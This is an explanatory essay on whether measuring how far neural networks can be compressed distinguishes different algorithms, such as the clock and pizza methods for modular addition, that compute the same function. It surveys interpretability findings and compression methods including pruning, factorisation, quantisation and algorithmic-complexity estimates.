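# Can compressibility distinguish different algorithms that compute the same function in neural networks?

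## What does it mean to compress a network, and what is an algorithm inside one?

Compressing a neural network means storing it in less space while keeping it about as good at its task. A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, and engineers compress it by rounding those numbers, deleting some of them or encoding them more compactly. Two networks can give the same answer to every possible input but reach it by different internal steps. Can the compressed sizes of such networks show which steps each one uses?

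The answer matters because networks with identical test results may rely on very different computations, one sound and one a brittle shortcut (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Such networks can behave differently on new inputs or after someone modifies them. Working out a network's procedure by hand is slow, so if we could identify the procedure from a single number, the network's compressed size, we would have a very quick check.

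### A small network and a small task

The adjustable numbers are the network's weights, and they sit on the connections between simple units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and passes the total through a fixed function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For example, if a neuron has weights 2 and −1, inputs of 3 and 1 give 6 − 1 = 5, and ReLU outputs 5. Inputs of 1 and 4 give 2 − 4 = −2, and ReLU outputs 0. Without a function like ReLU, stacking layers would be pointless, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

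Weights start out random. Training consists of showing the network examples with known answers, measuring its error with a number called the loss, and adjusting every weight in the direction that lowers the loss, many thousands of times. The designers choose how the network learns but don't write the procedure it ends up following, so someone has to examine the trained network to find out what that procedure is.

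Modular addition means computing a + b and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number p. Hours on a clock work this way with p = 12. A meeting that starts at 10 and lasts 3 hours ends at 1, so 10 + 3 = 1 (mod 12). In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on this task with p = 59. There are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible inputs, so a researcher with a laptop can check whether two networks agree on all of them, which is impractical for most tasks.

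The number 10 starts out as just one of 59 symbols to the network, not as a quantity. For each symbol, the network stores a list of numbers called an embedding, which training adjusts along with the network's other parameters. Given a and b, the network looks up their embeddings, passes them through its layers of neurons and produces 59 scores, called logits, one for each possible answer. The answer with the highest logit is the network's prediction.

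### Function, algorithm, circuit

"How a network works" can mean several things, and three levels need keeping apart.

A network's function is its mapping from inputs to outputs. For modular addition with p = 59, this is a table with 3,481 rows, each giving a pair (a, b) and the predicted answer. Two networks compute the same function if their predictions match on every row, even if their logits differ. For example, one network might give the right answer a logit of 9 and the runner-up a 2, while another gives them 4 and 3, but both predict the same answer.

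An algorithm is the sequence of intermediate computations that leads from input to output, and many algorithms can compute the same function. *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* (Yanofsky, 2010) illustrates this with sorting. Suppose a teacher wants to put a pile of exam papers in alphabetical order. With mergesort, she repeatedly splits the pile in half until each pile holds one paper, then combines neighbouring piles by always taking whichever top paper comes earlier in the alphabet. With quicksort, she pulls out one paper, puts the names that come before it on the left and the names that come after it on the right, then sorts each of those two piles the same way. Both methods produce the same sorted pile, so a colleague who sees only that pile can't tell which one she used.

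A circuit is the particular set of neurons and weights that carries out an algorithm in one network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a part of the network's wiring diagram that contains at least one path from the inputs to the outputs. The paper describes the algorithm as the "what" of an explanation and the circuit as part of its "where". Yanofsky's counterpart to the circuit is the program. In Yanofsky's example, a professor teaches mergesort to a class, and students who code it independently each write a different program.

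The same thing happens easily inside networks. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the order of the numbers in the file but leaves every intermediate value and every answer the same. A layer of 100 neurons has about 10^158 such orderings, all of which implement the same algorithm.

A test set samples the function, while a compressor works on the weights, which belong to the circuit. The question is about the algorithm, which lies between the function and the circuit, and neither method measures it directly.

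The boundaries of that middle level are also imprecise. In *When are two algorithms the same?*, Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue that no precise rule sorts programs into "same algorithm" and "different algorithm" the way people intuitively do. One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Given 21 and 6, the modern version divides 21 by 6 to get remainder 3, then divides 6 by 3 to get remainder 0, so the answer is 3. Euclid's own version repeatedly subtracts 6 from 21 to get 15, 9 and 3, then subtracts 3 from 6 to get 3, and stops because the two numbers match. The subtracting version takes more steps, but a child who has not learned division can run it. Most mathematicians would still call both versions the Euclidean algorithm. Blass and his co-authors add that whether two programs count as the same algorithm depends on the purpose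 of the comparison. Someone running the program on a small device cares about its speed and memory, while someone using it in a proof cares about the idea behind it.

They also worry about chains of small changes. Quicksort can pick its first dividing paper at random, or take the middle one of three, or of five, and few people would call any of these a new algorithm. But if the number keeps growing until it covers the whole pile, finding the middle paper is nearly as much work as sorting. By then the method is no longer quicksort, though no single change clearly made it a different algorithm.

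Yanofsky concedes much of this. He defines an algorithm as a set of programs that are "essentially" the same, and admits that what counts as essential is subjective. His definition still has to fall somewhere between treating every program as its own algorithm and treating all programs for the same function as one algorithm. *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025), which shares its title with Blass and colleagues' essay, proposes a distance between programs instead of a yes-or-no answer, based on chains of transformations that leave the function unchanged. These difficulties don't make the distinction useless, since almost everyone would say that mergesort and quicksort are different algorithms, and so are an efficient search and an exhaustive one. But they do mean that an experiment on whether compressibility distinguishes two algorithms assumes that there are two.

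### Lossless and lossy compression

Compression stores the same content in fewer bits by exploiting patterns. A file of a million ones shrinks to the instruction "print 1 a million times". A file of a million coin flips almost certainly has no pattern to exploit, so the shortest way to convey it is to send the whole file. Compression is lossless when the receiver can recover the original exactly, as in both examples. No lossless method shrinks every file, because each file needs its own compressed version and there are fewer short files than long ones.

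After lossy compression, the original can't be recovered exactly. JPEG, for example, makes photograph files much smaller by discarding fine detail that the eye barely notices. The compression ratio is the original size divided by the compressed size, so a 12-megabyte photograph that shrinks to 3 megabytes has a ratio of 4.

Lossless compression works poorly on a network's weights. The weights start as random numbers and training changes them in partly random steps, so much of their content is noise, which does not compress. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) make this point in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* and conclude that the size of the compressed file mostly measures the noise. We need a lossy method, like JPEG for images, that discards detail the network does not use.

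For a photograph the eye decides what is dispensable. For a network DeMoss and colleagues let the loss decide. If θ stands for the original weights, θ̂ for the simplified ones and L for the loss, they accept the simplification as long as

|L(θ) − L(θ̂)| < ε,

where ε is a tolerance fixed in advance. How far the individual weights have moved is irrelevant. A large change that leaves the loss alone is free, and a tiny change that wrecks the answers is not allowed.

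Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, describe the same idea as a procedure. They choose a compression method with adjustable strength, increase the strength until the loss has risen from its original value L to L + ε, and record the strength at that point. A network is highly compressible if it can be compressed a lot before its loss reaches L + ε.

A network's compression ratio is meaningful only when stated with its tolerance, the amount of damage the compression is allowed to do. If unlimited damage were allowed, every network could be compressed to an empty file. The ratio also depends on the method, since rounding weights yields different savings from deleting them, and several measures of compressibility are in use.

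### Why a small network suggests a clean algorithm

Nothing so far connects size with the way a network works. The connection comes from comparing two extreme ways of getting modular addition right.

One way to describe addition mod p is to store every answer. With p = 59 there are 3,481 answers, and each takes log₂ 59 ≈ 5.9 bits, for a total of about 20,500 bits. A table that uses the fact that a + b = b + a needs only 1,770 entries, or about 10,400 bits. The rule itself fits in one line of code: add the numbers, and subtract 59 if the result is 59 or more. A description gets shorter with each regularity it uses, and the rule uses all of them.

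Networks have plenty of room for the table. If each embedding has 128 entries, the embeddings alone hold 59 × 128 = 7,552 weights. At 32 bits each, these take up about 242,000 bits, nearly twelve times what the whole table of answers needs. We therefore can't tell from the network's raw size whether it memorised the table. We might be able to tell from how much of that room it actually uses, which compression is supposed to estimate. Urdshals and colleagues reason that a network that memorises its training data uses a relatively large fraction of its weights to do so, while one that has found a general solution uses few, so the second should withstand much more compression. They trace the informal link between compressibility and complexity back to work by LeCun and colleagues in 1989. DeMoss and colleagues reach the same contrast by starting from the data. A lookup table explains every example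 perfectly, but it compresses nothing because it is exactly as long as the information it replaces.

These ideas apply naturally to grokking, in which a network generalises long after it has fitted its training data. For a long stretch of training, the network correctly answers the sums it trained on but fails on those held back, before it learns to answer both. According to *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit compete inside the network. The generalising circuit is more efficient, which roughly means that it produces equally strong logits with smaller weights. However, it develops more slowly during training, so the memorising circuit forms first and the generalising circuit later displaces it.

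Efficiency in that sense concerns the magnitude of the weights, not quite the number of bits they need. DeMoss and colleagues warn that small weights can still carry a lot of fine detail. Liu, Zhong and Tegmark (2023), in *Grokking as Compression*, attribute grokking entirely to compression. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking*, treat a drop in the measured complexity of the weights as a sign that the network has abandoned brute-force storage for a "parsimonious" algorithm. Researchers have thus come to treat high compressibility as a sign that a network runs a clean algorithm.

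Compressibility is reasonable evidence against memorisation, provided the network still answers correctly, since a network that outputs 0 for every input also compresses well. If storing the answers takes many bits and the network compresses to few, it must be using some regularity instead of storing them. Failure to compress is weaker evidence for memorisation. The network may have memorised the answers, or it may follow a pattern that the compressor missed, because the compressed size is only an upper bound on the size needed.

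But the argument only helps tell a rule from a table, not one rule from another. Mergesort and quicksort each fit in a dozen or so lines of code, while a printed list of every possible pile of papers with its sorted version would fill a library. Someone who knows only that a file is short can tell that it holds a method, but not whether the method is mergesort or quicksort. The same is true of modular addition. Zhong and colleagues describe two algorithms that trained networks use for it, the clock and the pizza, and report that some networks use other, more complex procedures. The clock and the pizza are both rules, and the case against memorisation gives no reason to expect one to compress further than the other.

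## How do the clock and pizza algorithms add two numbers?

Both algorithms represent each number as a point on a circle. The clock algorithm multiplies the two points' coordinates in a way that adds their angles. The pizza algorithm averages the two points and uses the direction of the midpoint to find the sum.

### The clock

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) discovered the clock algorithm, which they called Fourier multiplication in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113 and worked out from its weights how it did so. A transformer is a network that reads a sequence of symbols, here a and b, and moves information between them with a mechanism called attention.

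The network first turns each number into a point on a circle. The embedding of a contains the coordinates (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p is the angle from one number to the next and the whole number k is the frequency. For example, an ordinary clock face has p = 12. With k = 1, w is 30°, so 0 sits at 0°, 1 at 30° and 2 at 60°. With k = 5, w is 150°, and the twelve numbers fill the same twelve places in a different order.

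For 10 + 3 with k = 1, the number 10 is at 300°, with coordinates (0.5, −0.866), and 3 is at 90°, with coordinates (0, 1).

Next, the network adds the two angles. It has coordinates rather than angles, so it needs two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(wa + wb) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin(wa + wb) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

For 10 and 3, the first line gives 0.5 × 0 − (−0.866) × 1 = 0.866 and the second gives −0.866 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The point (0.866, 0.5) is at 30°, the angle for the number 1.

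Finally, the network scores each possible answer c by how close its point lies to the result. The logit is

cos(w(a + b − c)),

which equals 1 for the right answer. In the example, the answer 1 scores 1, its neighbours 0 and 2 score 0.866, and 7, on the far side of the circle, scores −1.

The middle step is difficult because it multiplies one input by another. A neuron only adds up weighted inputs, so it can't do this directly. Attention can, because it uses the inputs to compute how much to draw from each symbol, then multiplies the symbol's content by that amount. Both factors depend on the input, so the result contains the kind of products the identities need.

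When p is large, a single circle gives the right answer only a slightly higher score than the closest wrong answers. With p = 59 and k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.994, so a little noise could change the prediction. Networks therefore run several frequencies in parallel and add the scores. The waves all peak at the right answer but mostly differ elsewhere. With frequencies 3, 17 and 44, for example, the right answer scores 3 and no wrong answer scores above 1.94.

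Nanda and colleagues found that their main network used five frequencies. Its performance fell to chance when they removed those five, and improved slightly when they removed all the others instead. This is good evidence that the network computes with these waves and doesn't merely contain them.

### The pizza

Zhong and colleagues wanted to know what happens when a network can't use attention to multiply. They compared two networks with p = 59. Model B is a standard one-layer transformer. In Model A they replaced the attention weights with a constant, so the network can do little more than add the two embeddings together before passing them to a layer of ReLU neurons. Model B runs the clock and Model A runs the pizza. (One sentence in their paper swaps the labels, but its measurements leave no doubt.)

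The pizza starts from the same circular embeddings. It then averages the two points, which gives a midpoint inside the circle:

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The bracket gives a direction at half the angle of the sum, and the factor in front gives the midpoint's distance from the centre. If that factor is negative, the midpoint lies on the opposite side of the centre.

For 10 and 3 on the twelve-number circle, the midpoint is (0.25, 0.067). It lies at 15°, half the angle of the correct answer, 1, and 0.26 from the centre. The numbers 7 and 6 also add up to 1, and their midpoint lies directly opposite, at 195° and 0.97 from the centre. All pairs that add up to 1 have midpoints on this line through the centre. Each answer therefore corresponds to two opposite slices of the disc, which is why the algorithm is called "pizza".

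To find the answer, the network must double the midpoint's angle. Doubling 15° gives 30°, and doubling 195° gives 390°, which is 30° again, so both slices lead to the answer 1. Absolute values can do this approximately, because

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

for every angle t. The two sides never differ by more than about 0.17. For a midpoint (x, y), the first coordinate of the doubled point is roughly |x| − |y|, and the second is roughly (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2, which is the same formula on axes turned by 45°.

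For 10 and 3, this gives 0.25 − 0.067 = 0.183 and (0.317 − 0.183)/√2 = 0.095. The point (0.183, 0.095) lies at about 27°, close to the ideal 30°. The network scores each answer as the clock algorithm does, by comparing this point with the answer's place on the circle. It correctly predicts 1, which scores highest at 0.206, followed by 0 at 0.183 and 2 at 0.174.

ReLU neurons can compute absolute values easily, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The pizza therefore needs no multiplication of inputs. If the doubling were exact, its logit would be

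|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The pizza's logit is the clock's logit multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre. The clock gives the right answer a score of 1 for both 10 + 3 and 7 + 6. The pizza gives it 0.26 for 10 + 3 and 0.97 for 7 + 6, because its score depends on how close together the two inputs lie on the circle.

### Where the pizza fails, and how networks repair it

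The pizza algorithm fails when the two numbers lie opposite each other. On the twelve-number circle, 10 sits at 300° and 4 at 120°, so their midpoint is the centre, which belongs to no slice, and every answer scores 0. The same happens for 9 and 3, even though the correct answers differ (10 + 4 = 2 and 9 + 3 = 0). The clock algorithm gives the correct answer a score of 1 in both cases.

Since 59 is odd, no two of Model A's numbers lie exactly opposite each other on a circle, but some come close. The model's frequencies include 3 and 17. On the frequency-3 circle, numbers that differ by 10 are almost opposite, and the pizza algorithm's score shrinks to 3% of its full size. On the frequency-17 circle, the same numbers are only seven places apart, and the score is 93% of its full size. Using several circles in parallel matters more for the pizza algorithm than for the clock algorithm, because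 pairs that score weakly on one circle can score strongly on another.

Zhong and colleagues also found a more specific repair, which they call an accompanying pizza. It is an extra circle where the step between neighbouring numbers is twice as large, so numbers that were opposite now coincide. With a step of 60°, both 10 and 4 sit at 240°, and so does their midpoint. The network reverses the midpoint's direction to get 60° and compares this with the original circle, where 2, the right answer, sits at 60°. For 9 and 3, the midpoint is at 180°, and reversing it gives 0°, the place of 0.

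The accompanying pizza's logit works out to

−cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c)).

It helps most for opposite numbers. For numbers close together, it lowers the score of the right answer, so it's useful only as a small correction. It matters very little in the finished Model A, where accuracy stays at 99.7% without these extra circles. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the extra circles form early in training, when the main circles don't yet work well enough on their own, and become less important later.

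### How a layer of ReLU neurons doubles an angle

Trained networks don't double the angle with the bare formula |cos t| − |sin t|. In another network without attention, Zhong and colleagues found 44 neurons serving one circle, with weights that looked arbitrary but together produced a clean double-angle wave. They could check that the layer doubled the angle, but they had no simple explanation for why so many neurons combined so neatly.

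*Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains that the layer performs numerical integration. The layer estimates the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles, and each neuron contributes one rectangle.

Suppose the midpoint lies at angle t. A neuron's incoming weights define a direction φ, and the neuron outputs ReLU(cos(t − φ)), multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre. It therefore outputs something only if the midpoint lies within 90° of its direction. Its outgoing weight to answer c is proportional to cos(wc − 2φ), so the angle in its outgoing weights is twice the angle in its incoming ones. If the neurons' directions cover the circle evenly, their sum approximates the integral

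∫ ReLU(cos(t − φ)) · cos(wc − 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2t − wc)

over a full turn. Since 2t is the angle of a + b, the right-hand side is the wave cos(w(a + b − c)) that the network needs, up to a constant.

The absolute-value formula is a very coarse version of this sum. Four neurons with directions 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° and outgoing weights +1, −1, +1 and −1 add up to exactly |cos t| − |sin t|. With more neurons, the rectangles are thinner and the sum approximates cos 2t more closely.

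In Yip and colleagues' main network, which has 512 such neurons and four main frequencies, the sum differs from the exact integral by only 3% to 5%. They repeated the analysis on 151 networks with different random starting weights and training examples. In 100 of these, every neuron used the same main frequency for its inputs and outputs. Those 100 networks had 358 circles in total, and for 295 of the circles every measured error was below 10%. The account fits most of these pizza networks well, but not all.

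The same neurons also correct the pizza algorithm's weakness on opposite pairs. In about 84% of these neurons, the second-strongest wave has twice the frequency of the strongest. Yip and colleagues calculate that this weaker wave adds −cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c)) to the logits, up to a constant, which is the formula for the accompanying pizza. The correction works so well that the network's total logits fit the clock's formula better than the pizza's.

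*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why the neurons' directions need to cover the circle. He and colleagues trained networks without attention on addition modulo 23, and again found one frequency per neuron, doubled angles and evenly spread directions. Each neuron produces the wanted wave plus two unwanted ones that depend on its direction. When the directions are evenly spread, the unwanted waves cancel, leaving the wanted one, which He and colleagues compare to a majority vote among biased voters.

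They prove this for an idealised network that squares its inputs instead of using ReLU and represents every frequency equally. Even that network's scores systematically have false peaks at 2a and 2b, half as high as the correct peak at a + b. For 10 + 3 modulo 23, the highest score goes to 13, and the false peaks are at 20 and 6. Larger weights widen the gap between the scores until the right answer gets nearly all the probability.

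He and colleagues also replaced the ReLU in a trained network with other functions, without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |x|, x² and x⁴ but fell to about 4% with x and x³. The functions that work treat positive and negative inputs at least partly alike, as the two opposite slices require. With x², the network multiplies its inputs, as a clock does, because (x + y)² contains 2xy. Weights that learned to add with a pizza's nonlinearity therefore still work when the network uses multiplication.

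Chance largely decides which frequency a neuron ends up with. According to He and colleagues, all frequencies are present in each neuron at the start and grow during training. The one that comes to dominate is usually one that begins strong, with its incoming and outgoing angles already close to the doubled relation. They call this a lottery ticket mechanism. Two networks with the same algorithm can therefore use different circles.

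Networks can also use different numbers of circles. Most of Yip and colleagues' networks have three to five main frequencies, while He and colleagues' network uses all 11 available modulo 23. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which one-layer networks without attention used every available frequency and transformers used far fewer. This matters for compression because a network with 11 circles probably has more to store than one with four, even if it treats every circle the same way.

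### Two measurements that separate Model A from Model B

To sort hundreds of trained networks, Zhong and colleagues devised two measurements that a program can make automatically.

The first, gradient symmetricity, measures how similarly the network responds to small changes in a's embedding and in b's. A gradient lists how strongly a logit responds to a small change in each coordinate of an embedding. The program computes one gradient for a's embedding and one for b's, then takes their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if in opposite directions. Gradient symmetricity is the average of this similarity over 100 random choices of a, b and c.

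The pizza algorithm uses only the sum of the two embeddings, so the gradients for a and b are identical and their average similarity is 1. The clock algorithm multiplies the embeddings together, so the gradient for each depends on the other. For an ideal clock, the similarity is cos(w(a − b)), which averages 0 over all pairs. The average similarity is 99.37% for Model A and 33.36% for Model B. Model B is therefore far from the pizza, but it doesn't exactly match the ideal clock either.

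Distance irrelevance looks at the logit of the correct answer. In the pizza, that logit depends on how far apart a and b are, while in the clock it shouldn't. The measurement is

q = (average spread among pairs with the same difference a − b) / (spread among all pairs),

where spread means standard deviation. If the difference between a and b fully determines the logit, then pairs with the same difference have no spread and q is 0. If the difference has no bearing on it, q is close to 1. Model A scores 0.17 and Model B 0.85. Zhong and colleagues typically find 0 to 0.4 for pizzas and 0.4 to 1 for clocks, though in their main experiment they set the dividing line at 0.6.

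"The Clock and the Pizza" uses gradient symmetricity mainly to rule out the clock, and treats low distance irrelevance as the deciding evidence for the pizza. This seems right, because Model A's architecture adds the embeddings together almost at once, so its gradients would be nearly symmetric whatever its later layers did.

High distance irrelevance is weaker evidence for the clock. Zhong and colleagues tested networks that have no attention to multiply with and that place the two embeddings side by side instead of adding them. These networks still generally had very high distance irrelevance.

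A mathematical result in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) suggests how this can happen. It concerns a layer of ReLU neurons in which each neuron has a random angle φ₁ for a, an independent random angle φ₂ for b, and the sum φ₁ + φ₂ in its outgoing weights. As the number of neurons grows, the probability that the network adds correctly approaches 1. Averaging over the angles also removes any dependence on a − b, so the network produces the clock's logits using only ReLU neurons.

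From a high value alone, we can therefore infer that a network isn't a plain pizza, but we can't infer whether or how it multiplies. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports values between 0.976 and 0.990 for all of its networks, which were trained on addition modulo 31 with several learning rules. Those networks are clearly not plain pizzas.

### What decides which algorithm a network learns

Model A and Model B differ only in their attention, so Zhong and colleagues built networks in between. They introduced a number α, the attention rate, and replaced each matrix of attention weights M with

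αM + (1 − α)J,

where J is a matrix of ones. At α = 1 the network has ordinary attention, like Model B, and at α = 0 it has constant attention, like Model A. They trained many one-layer transformers with α chosen at random between 0 and 1. In one set every network had width 128, which is the length of its embeddings, and in another the width varied from 32 to 512. Each network trained on 80% of the possible sums, and the researchers kept only those that answered all the remaining sums correctly.

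Among networks with circular embeddings, those with a low attention rate mostly learned the pizza and those with a high rate mostly learned the clock. At a fixed width, the change was fairly sharp. Wider networks needed a higher attention rate to learn the clock, and the boundary between the two regions was almost a straight line. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to wider networks having more capable linear layers, while each attention weight remains a single number. This favours the pizza, which relies on the linear layers.

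If that is right, a wide enough network should be able to learn the pizza algorithm even with ordinary attention. After several attempts with width 1024 and α = 1, Zhong and colleagues got a network with a gradient symmetricity of 99.5% and a distance irrelevance of 0.156, well within the pizza's range. This shows that a network this wide can learn the pizza algorithm with ordinary attention, but not how often it does.

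Some networks may also mix the two algorithms. Each network uses several circles in parallel, so some could work as clocks and others as pizzas. Zhong and colleagues suggest that this happens in networks near the boundary. The mixture may also change during training. In one network with ordinary attention, they saw a pizza-like pattern early on that gradually disappeared.

A typical clock network and a typical pizza network differ in how they use attention as well as in their algorithm, so if one compresses further than the other, the difference in architecture might be the reason. A fair comparison would need clocks and pizzas with the same width and attention rate, which should be easiest to find near the boundary.

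### Networks that fit neither description

The clock and pizza algorithms both require circular embeddings, but most of the trained networks failed the test for these. Of the one-layer transformers that learned the task, 34.31% passed. The share was lower among deeper networks, at 9.95% with two layers, 11.55% with three and 6.08% with four.

The test finds the four directions in which a network's embeddings vary most, and checks how closely the values along each direction follow a single wave. The average match must reach 99.5%. A network with one untidy circle could fail, so some of the rejected networks may still run something like a clock or a pizza. Zhong and colleagues show two others that look quite different, and leave open how these networks add. In one, the numbers lie roughly along a line in the main direction, and in the other, they trace a looping curve in three dimensions.

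*Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls circular structure "a robust empirical regularity" across studies of modular addition, and cites Zhong and colleagues among its examples. Circles do appear in many studies, but the 34.31% figure means we can't assume that any particular network has them. We can still compute distance irrelevance for a network without circles, so a program that used it alone would label every such network a clock or a pizza.

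Researchers dispute the clock and pizza labels even for circular networks. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined Zhong and colleagues' published clock and pizza networks, one of each. They found the pizza algorithm's disc of midpoints in the first layer of neurons in both networks, and concluded that both run the same algorithm.

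## How is the compressibility of a network measured?

Researchers measure a network's compressibility in several ways, each of which detects a different kind of redundancy in the weights.

An idealised embedding matrix for addition modulo 59 can illustrate most of the differences. It has 59 rows (one per number) and 128 columns, and stores only four circles, which give each number eight coordinates. In this example, training has mixed these coordinates across all 128 columns, so almost none of the 7,552 entries is zero.

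### Pruning

Pruning sets weights to zero. Magnitude pruning starts with the weights closest to zero, on the assumption that they contribute least. Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking vs. Learning*, rank the weights within each layer by absolute value, set the smallest fraction q of each layer to zero, and measure the accuracy a(q) on examples held back from training. They do this for values of q from 0 to 1 and condense the resulting curve into a score:

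c = 1/(1 − ∫a(q)dq).

The integral is the area under the curve. If a network keeps perfect accuracy until 90% of its weights are removed and then fails completely, the area is 0.9 and the score is 10, which is also its compression ratio. For curves that decline gradually, the score averages over all levels of damage, which avoids having to choose a tolerance.

Curves with different shapes can have the same average. Suppose network A stays at 100% accuracy until it has lost 80% of its weights, then drops to 0. Its area is 0.8 and its score is 5. Network B stays at 100% until it has lost 60% of its weights, then declines in a straight line to 0. Its area is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, so its score is also 5. But someone who can accept a drop of five percentage points could remove 80% of A's weights and only 62% of B's, which gives ratios of 5 and 2.6.

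Greedy pruning tries deleting each remaining weight in turn, removes the one whose deletion does the least damage, and repeats. Unlike pruning by size, this protects small weights that matter, but it is slow. Manning-Coe and colleagues' modular addition network has 174,193 parameters, so choosing the first one to delete would take that many tests. Greedy pruning also tests only one deletion at a time. If weights of 5 and −5 multiply identical inputs, they cancel out and both could be removed, but removing either one alone changes the result. Magnitude pruning keeps them too, because they are large.

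Another way to estimate a weight's importance, which takes less computation, is to measure how strongly the network's output probabilities respond to small changes in it. Manning-Coe and colleagues tried this method, which they call Fisher pruning, and were puzzled that it worked worse than pruning by size. How the weights are ranked also matters. In a network that classified images of a simulated magnet, ranking all the weights in a single list seemed to allow more pruning than ranking them layer by layer. They call this an artefact, because most of the smallest weights were in one large layer, where they could be removed with little harm.

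Pruning removes weights that a network doesn't need, but it misses patterns among the weights that remain. Our example embedding has hardly any zeros, so at a strict tolerance pruning would save almost nothing, even though the matrix is highly regular.

### Low-rank factorisation

Low-rank factorisation replaces a matrix with a product of smaller ones. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, writes the matrix as a sum of patterns, each of which is a column multiplied by a row and by a number for its strength. Keeping only the n strongest patterns reduces a matrix of d₁ rows and d₂ columns to d₁n + n + nd₂ numbers.

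The example embedding has eight underlying coordinates, so n = 8 reproduces it exactly. This takes 59 × 8 + 8 + 8 × 128 = 1,504 numbers instead of 7,552, a ratio of 5. With eleven circles, n would be 22 and the ratio would be 1.8. Factorising the embedding therefore roughly measures the number of circles. A clock and a pizza that used the same four circles would get the same ratio for this matrix.

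Factorisation doesn't exploit the fact that the columns it keeps are waves, which a short formula could generate from four frequencies. The result also depends on which matrices are factorised. When Urdshals and colleagues factorised language models, they left the embeddings uncompressed. In the smaller models the embeddings hold most of the parameters, so the total size barely changed however much they compressed the rest.

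### Quantisation

Quantisation rounds the weights to a limited set of values. Urdshals and colleagues use evenly spaced values between −r and r, and clamp any weight outside that range to the nearest end. With r = 0.6 and a spacing of 0.2, for example, there are seven values, so each weight fits in 3 bits. A weight of 0.27 becomes 0.2, and one of 0.9 becomes 0.6. For each number of grid intervals, n_q, they search for the r that gives the lowest loss. They then find the smallest n_q at which the loss rises by no more than ε, and call it the critical n_q.

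Each weight takes log₂ n_q bits. If the critical n_q is 16, four bits per weight are enough, and a network stored at 32 bits per weight shrinks by a factor of 8.

Rounding the weights compresses a network by removing precision it doesn't need. It uses the same number of bits for every weight, including useless ones, and doesn't make use of any pattern among them. Rounding the example embedding to 4 bits gives a compression ratio of 8, and so would rounding a matrix of random numbers. The two differ only in how much the rounding increases the loss.

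### Searching the weights for patterns

Another approach estimates the Kolmogorov complexity of the weights, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs them. No procedure can compute this length for every object, but we can estimate it for small ones by running random programs and counting how often each output appears. Outputs that have short programs appear more often, and an output with probability 2⁻²⁰ has a complexity of about 20 bits, up to a constant. To estimate these probabilities, researchers have run tiny abstract computers, over 26 trillion of them in the most extensive count, and recorded how often each small pattern of zeros and ones came out.

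The result is a lookup table of complexities for small patterns. To score a larger object, we cut it into blocks and add up the table's values for the distinct blocks. If a block occurs several times, we count its value once and add the logarithm of its number of occurrences.

*Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* (Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) adapts this to network weights with a method called QuBD. QuBD rounds each weight to an integer, say of 8 bits, and puts the first binary digit of every weight in one grid, the second in another, and so on. With 4 bits, 4 is 0100 and 13 is 1101, so the first grid gets 0 and 1, and the second gets 1 and 1. QuBD then scores each grid in blocks of 4 × 4, adds up the scores and divides by the total for random weights. A result near 1 means that the method found no structure.

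QuBD describes a network's rounded weights without running the network. It includes weights that don't affect the answers, so its score involves no tolerance for lost accuracy. The score tracked learning in some experiments. When a network grokked a modular arithmetic task with p = 97, its QuBD complexity stayed high while it failed on held-back examples, then fell once it generalised. In networks trained on pictures of clothing, the score fell as accuracy improved with more training data. Estimates for the same networks from gzip, an ordinary file compressor, and from an earlier block method that reduces each weight to a single bit showed no meaningful relation to learning.

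The method has two limitations. There are 65,536 possible 4 × 4 blocks of binary digits, and Bakhtiarifard and colleagues calculate that about 90% of them will have appeared after 2.4 million weights if the blocks are random. Beyond that, the score grows mainly by counting repeats. The method can also miss patterns larger than a block, such as waves that run down the 59 rows of our embedding.

The score also depends on which weights are next to each other. One rearrangement of an image network's weights raised the score by up to 12.5 percentage points, although three others changed it by at most 1.6. Swapping neurons could therefore in principle change the score, even though it leaves the algorithm unchanged.

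We can also put repetition into a network on purpose. In Bakhtiarifard, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Algorithmic Simplification of Neural Networks with Mosaic-of-Motifs*, each network consists of small blocks of weights drawn from a limited stock of "motifs". If there are k motifs of s weights each, every weight takes q bits and the network has B blocks, a complete description needs at most

ksq + B⌈log₂ k⌉

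bits plus a constant. The first term lists the motifs and the second says which motif goes where. A network of 8,000 weights at 32 bits each takes 256,000 bits. If it consists of 2,000 blocks of four weights and uses 16 motifs, it needs 2,048 + 8,000 = 10,048 bits, about a twenty-fifth as much.

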